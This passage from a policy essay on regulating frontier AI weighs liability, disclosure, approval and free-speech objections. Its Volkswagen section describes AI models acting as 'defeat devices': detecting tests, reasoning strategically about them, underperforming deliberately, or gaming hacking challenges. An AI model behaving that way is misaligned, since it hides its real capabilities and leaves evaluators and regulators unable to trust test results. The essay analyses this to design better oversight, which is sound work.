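where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is how much it lowers the probability of harm and *L* is the size of the harm. If testing with better tools would have cost $2 million and cut the chance of a $1 billion loss by half a percentage point, it would have saved $5 million on average, so skipping it was negligent. Under strict liability, the developer pays however careful it was. Either way, the families would have to show that the model made a difference, and the developer would argue that the criminals alone were responsible.

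*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defends relying on such general rules, which judges adapt case by case, because legislators are poor at forecasting technology and early statutes have hidden drawbacks. Liability also gives companies a reason to take precautions that no official has thought of. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for approval instead, because negligence is extremely hard to prove when people understand models so poorly. It adds that courts are unlikely to penalise a company for following industry practice, so companies gain little from inventing safer methods.

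Its other objection is that the damages could bankrupt the company. A developer with assets of $300 million cannot lose more than that, so the better tests are worth only $1.5 million to it, less than they cost. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers were willing to sell enough coverage. *Certified Safe* accepts liability as one part of a larger system, which seems right when the harms are too large for anyone to repay.

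### The incentive not to find a danger

All four designs can penalise a developer for learning that its model is dangerous. The developer may have to publish the finding, add safeguards or delay the release, and a plaintiff's lawyer may later use its records against it in court. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote legal guidance that warns companies about engineers who report design faults by email, because such messages can "swing a judge or a jury". They conclude that companies will tend to suppress records of danger unless the law requires those records.

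Their remedy is to make the records compulsory and let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its peers. Having no records would then count against the developer. This works against a developer that avoids writing things down, but less well against one that carefully documents a weak test.

A rough calculation shows how large a fine would change that developer's mind. Suppose its model has a danger that only careful testing would reveal, and that finding it would cost the developer $50 million in safeguards and lost sales. Suppose also that the government retests one model in ten and always finds the danger. A developer that tests weakly then has a 10% chance of paying the $50 million plus a fine. Careful testing is cheaper only if the fine exceeds $450 million, since 0.1 × (50 + 450) = 50. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum, 3% of worldwide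 turnover, reaches $450 million for a company with $15 billion in turnover.

Retesting more models would allow smaller fines. If the government retested half of them, the fine would need to exceed only $50 million. The calculation leaves out a developer's other reasons to look for dangers, such as its reputation, its staff's consciences and fear of a disaster. These reasons matter, but they are weakest in careless companies, which are the companies that most need regulating.

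A legislature could also presume that every new frontier model is dangerous and require safeguards until its developer shows otherwise, much as Anthropic now assumes that its leading models can help with known biological weapons. The developer could not avoid the safeguards by skipping the tests, but it could avoid them by testing badly and getting a low score. Someone else would therefore have to check how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's dangerous capabilities.

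### What Volkswagen's cheating shows

Volkswagen got around a fixed test for years. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* (September 2015) describes software that recognised an official emissions test and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The allegations covered about 482,000 diesel cars sold in the United States since 2008. Cars need a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency before sale, so this was a failure of approval as well as of a binding standard. Regulators uncovered the software only after researchers at West Virginia University tested the cars independently and raised questions.

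*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) applies the legal term "defeat device" to AI. A defeat device detects when it is being tested and covertly changes its behaviour, so it performs differently in the test than in use. Ferrara's clearest deliberate example is from April 2025, when Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick to the public leaderboard LMArena. That version briefly ranked second, but Meta released a different one. LMArena said Meta had not interpreted its policy as LMArena expected, and revised the policy. A regulator can prevent this particular problem by checking that the tested weights are the ones customers use.

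The comparison is weaker when nobody planned the deception. Volkswagen installed its software, whereas a model may learn during training to behave differently when it recognises a test. Ferrara notes that rules about an operator's culpability do not fit a device that no operator installed. Legislators could avoid that problem by treating any large difference between tested and real behaviour as a breach, whatever its cause, and requiring the developer to report and correct it.

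Measuring the gap would also be harder than it was for cars. Researchers can drive a car on an ordinary road and measure its exhaust, but they cannot observe a model helping with a real biological attack. Inspectors could read Volkswagen's software, but they cannot read a model's weights in the same way.

Cheating on a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because it raises the model's capability score. NIST describes models that searched the internet for solutions to hacking challenges, or crashed a target server when the task was to exploit a particular flaw. Deliberate underperformance is closer to what Volkswagen did. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that some models reason about how to respond strategically when they detect a test.

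The lesson that carries over to AI is to test products in use, in ways the manufacturer cannot predict. Emissions law combines laboratory tests with checks on the road and gives outsiders a role in enforcement. Independent evaluators would play a similar role for AI if they could retest the public version of a model without warning. Ferrara recommends varying details that could reveal a test, such as the standing instructions and who appears to be asking.

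### How early and how firmly to intervene

Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* argues for starting with disclosure. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench bad policies and acting too late may leave society exposed. A disclosure law addresses this dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives a similar rationale for California's choice of transparency over restrictions on capability. Singer and colleagues call California's law a first step and want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

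Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell explain why weak evidence need not delay this kind of law. They distinguish process regulation, which governs how developers work, from substantive regulation, which limits what they may do with their systems. Uncertainty can justify postponing a ban on certain models, but it is also a reason to require tests and records now, because these reduce the uncertainty. Opponents of this view include the investor Martin Casado, who wanted no new rules until people understood how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

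Waiting for harm to appear is a poor way to learn about rare disasters. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth in 1986. Nine successes rule out only failure rates above about 28%, by the same calculation that gives the upper bound for clean trials.

Critics of disclosure think it leaves too much to the companies. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance. Illinois's audits will only partly solve this problem, because they check a company against its own promises.

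On September 16, 2026, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate, asking that the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. They also asked for mandatory independent evaluations before models are used inside or outside the company, and for federal rules that states can strengthen. They argue that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow. The organisations ranged from Consumer Reports and Common Cause to the Institute for Family Studies, and five individuals also signed, including the New York legislator Alex Bores.

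The letter does not say what the standards should contain, which is the hardest part. There is no agreed score at which a model becomes too dangerous. A government could still require a minimum effort to bring out a model's abilities, evaluators whom the developer does not choose, and a stated safety margin. It could add pass marks where the evidence supports them.

A more cautious position is that officials should intervene only when a danger is imminent. The emergency power in the SAFE AI Act resembles this. Anthropic's leaked draft, which would require officials to persuade a court, reflects a similar wariness of government. Supporters can argue that a government able to block models on suspicion could use that power to punish companies it dislikes. Hashim quotes Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic worries more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government can enforce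 rules against everyone.

This position suits incidents already under way. In the hospital case, officials would have had no grounds to act until the criminals attacked. They could then have ordered the developer to cut off the criminals' access, which might have protected other hospitals but would have come too late for the first one.

At the other extreme, some people think no current test can justify releasing the most capable systems. Cohen and colleagues argued this about long-term planning agents. Ferrara does not go as far, but thinks evaluators should assume some probability that a model is trying to detect the test. If a clean result were no evidence of safety, requiring approval before release would amount to a ban, and disclosure rules would only make developers publish uninformative numbers.

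A bad test result can justify stopping a release, but whether a clean one can justify going ahead depends on the stakes as well as the evidence. If the harm from a catastrophe would be 200 times the benefit of the release, a developer should proceed only if the chance of catastrophe is below 0.5%. If the harm would be five times the benefit, the chance need only be below 20%. Two people who agree about what a test shows can therefore disagree about the release because they judge the stakes differently.

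### Expertise, cost and outdated rules

Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported in October that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. An approval agency would need expert staff before it could make good decisions. If each review took six specialists eight weeks, or about one working year in total, reviewing 30 models a year would need about 30 specialists. The EU's AI Office had 40 people working on AI safety for all its duties. Hiring that many is feasible, though qualified people are scarce.

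The other designs need expertise too. Under liability, judges and juries decide the technical questions, perhaps years later, after hearing from experts paid by each side. Disclosure needs readers who can recognise a weak test. A shortage of experts is therefore more a reason to begin with fewer models and build an agency early than to prefer the courts.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face used $400,000 in tokens, which is 0.08% of the $500 million in revenue at which California's main duties begin. Casper and colleagues add that the leading developers have already publicly committed to risk assessments and staged releases, so a law requiring them would impose little extra work.

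Funding is the more serious problem. OpenAI, whose models were involved in the attack, paid for the tokens METR used in its inquiry. A compulsory fee on all large developers would fund such work without letting any of them withdraw the money. New York will charge developers for its new office, and American drug companies already pay fees that help fund the review of their products. Industry funding can still influence a regulator, but less easily when no single company controls the money.

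A standard can also go out of date. A pass mark on the Cybench hacking challenges, for example, would already be useless. *From Principles to Rules* examines the choice between broad principles, which age slowly but are harder to enforce, and specific rules, which are easier to enforce but age faster. Legislators can use both by putting the principle in the statute and letting an agency revise the tests. Hashim reports that Nat Purser of the organisation AVERI, commenting on Anthropic's draft, said that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system that can evolve.

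Companies may reply that an agency with that much discretion makes the rules unpredictable. Publishing new tests a few months before they become binding would help, though it would also give developers time to train their models for them. An agency could publish the subject and difficulty of a test but keep the questions secret.

### Open-weight models and small developers

Some opponents of binding rules worry about their effect on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Independent researchers and small companies depend on these models. An approval requirement could make it impossible to publish weights if the regulator required developers to control later use. Strict liability could have the same effect by making developers pay for what strangers do with their models.

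But in the hospital case, a developer that had published the weights could not have added safeguards or cut off anyone's access afterwards. This justifies more thorough testing before an open release, including tests in which evaluators remove the safeguards and train the model further, but it does not justify banning open releases. Blocking a model prevents little harm if an equally capable one is already freely available, so a fair rule would consider how much danger the new release adds.

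Small developers have a different objection, which is that much of the cost of compliance does not depend on a company's size. A programme that costs $5 million a year would take 10% of the revenue of a company earning $50 million, but only 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. The revenue thresholds in the American laws largely address this objection, though they give a growing company a reason to keep its revenue just below the threshold.

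Some people would place duties on the companies that modify a model instead of on its original developer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) sees advantages in regulating these companies, but warns that this brings a larger and more varied group under the law. Regulators could concentrate on a few of them, but would then miss some risks. With lighter duties such as registration, officials could at least see who is modifying which models.

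Regulating only these companies could even make AI less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a bargain between a company that creates a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it, who then share the revenue. Weak safety rules that apply only to the specialist can reduce safety, perhaps because the creator does less safety work when it expects the specialist to make up the difference. Suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance and leave both better off, because each can count on the other's effort. The result is theoretical and concerns companies that bargain over revenue, so it has little bearing on criminals who download a model, but it is a reason not to exempt the original developer altogether.

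### The free-speech objection

In the United States, companies can also object that a law requiring them to publish information violates the First Amendment by compelling them to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains the three standards a court might apply, two of which are named after Supreme Court cases.

| Standard | What the law must satisfy | Usual result |
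|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest | The law rarely survives |
| *Central Hudson* | Directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | The law can survive |
| *Zauderer* | Purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome | The law usually survives |

The two easier standards apply to commercial speech, such as advertising, and courts disagree about what else counts as commercial speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold find that judges are more suspicious of laws that make a company offer a judgement, especially one that disparages its own product. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children, reasoning that the law made businesses "opine" on harm.

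The same court later made a similar distinction for climate reports. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, it let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. By analogy, a state could probably require a developer to disclose that its model completed 40% of a set of exercises. It would have more trouble defending a duty to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk, as the state laws on frontier AI require.

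A case brought by the AI developer xAI may settle part of this. It challenges California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law but applied the *Central Hudson* standard and thought xAI had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning. On November 18, the company asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse that refusal, and the court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

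Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes how a broad ruling for xAI could threaten the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at an organisation that filed a brief against xAI, expects the courts to favour California, but points out that even unsuccessful challenges are costly and can suspend laws unpredictably.

Defenders of disclosure have some support. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard of review to laws requiring accurate information about commercial products. Law360's *X Loses Challenge To NY Social Media Disclosure Law* reports that a federal judge upheld New York's requirement that social media companies disclose their content-moderation policies.

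Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require companies to disclose facts connected to a product that people use, and to avoid making them adopt the government's view of a disputed question. A law on frontier models could follow this advice by requiring developers to publish the test, the tools, the number of attempts and the score, and leaving the verdict on risk to a regulator or an independent evaluator. A law that made developers send their own verdict to officials in private might still be blocked, because the children's law that the Ninth Circuit blocked also had companies give their reports to the state and not to the public.

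Binding standards and approval mainly regulate what a developer does, so the objection to compelled speech is weaker against them. But xAI has made a broader argument in its suit against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, the company claims that developing a model is itself an "expressive act" and that the law would force it to redesign its systems to suit the state's views. If courts accepted this argument, developers could use it against any rule that made them change a model or withhold it. A state could defend a rule limiting a model's help with hacking hospitals more easily than a rule about discrimination, because the hacking rule concerns what people can do with the model, not the opinions it expresses.
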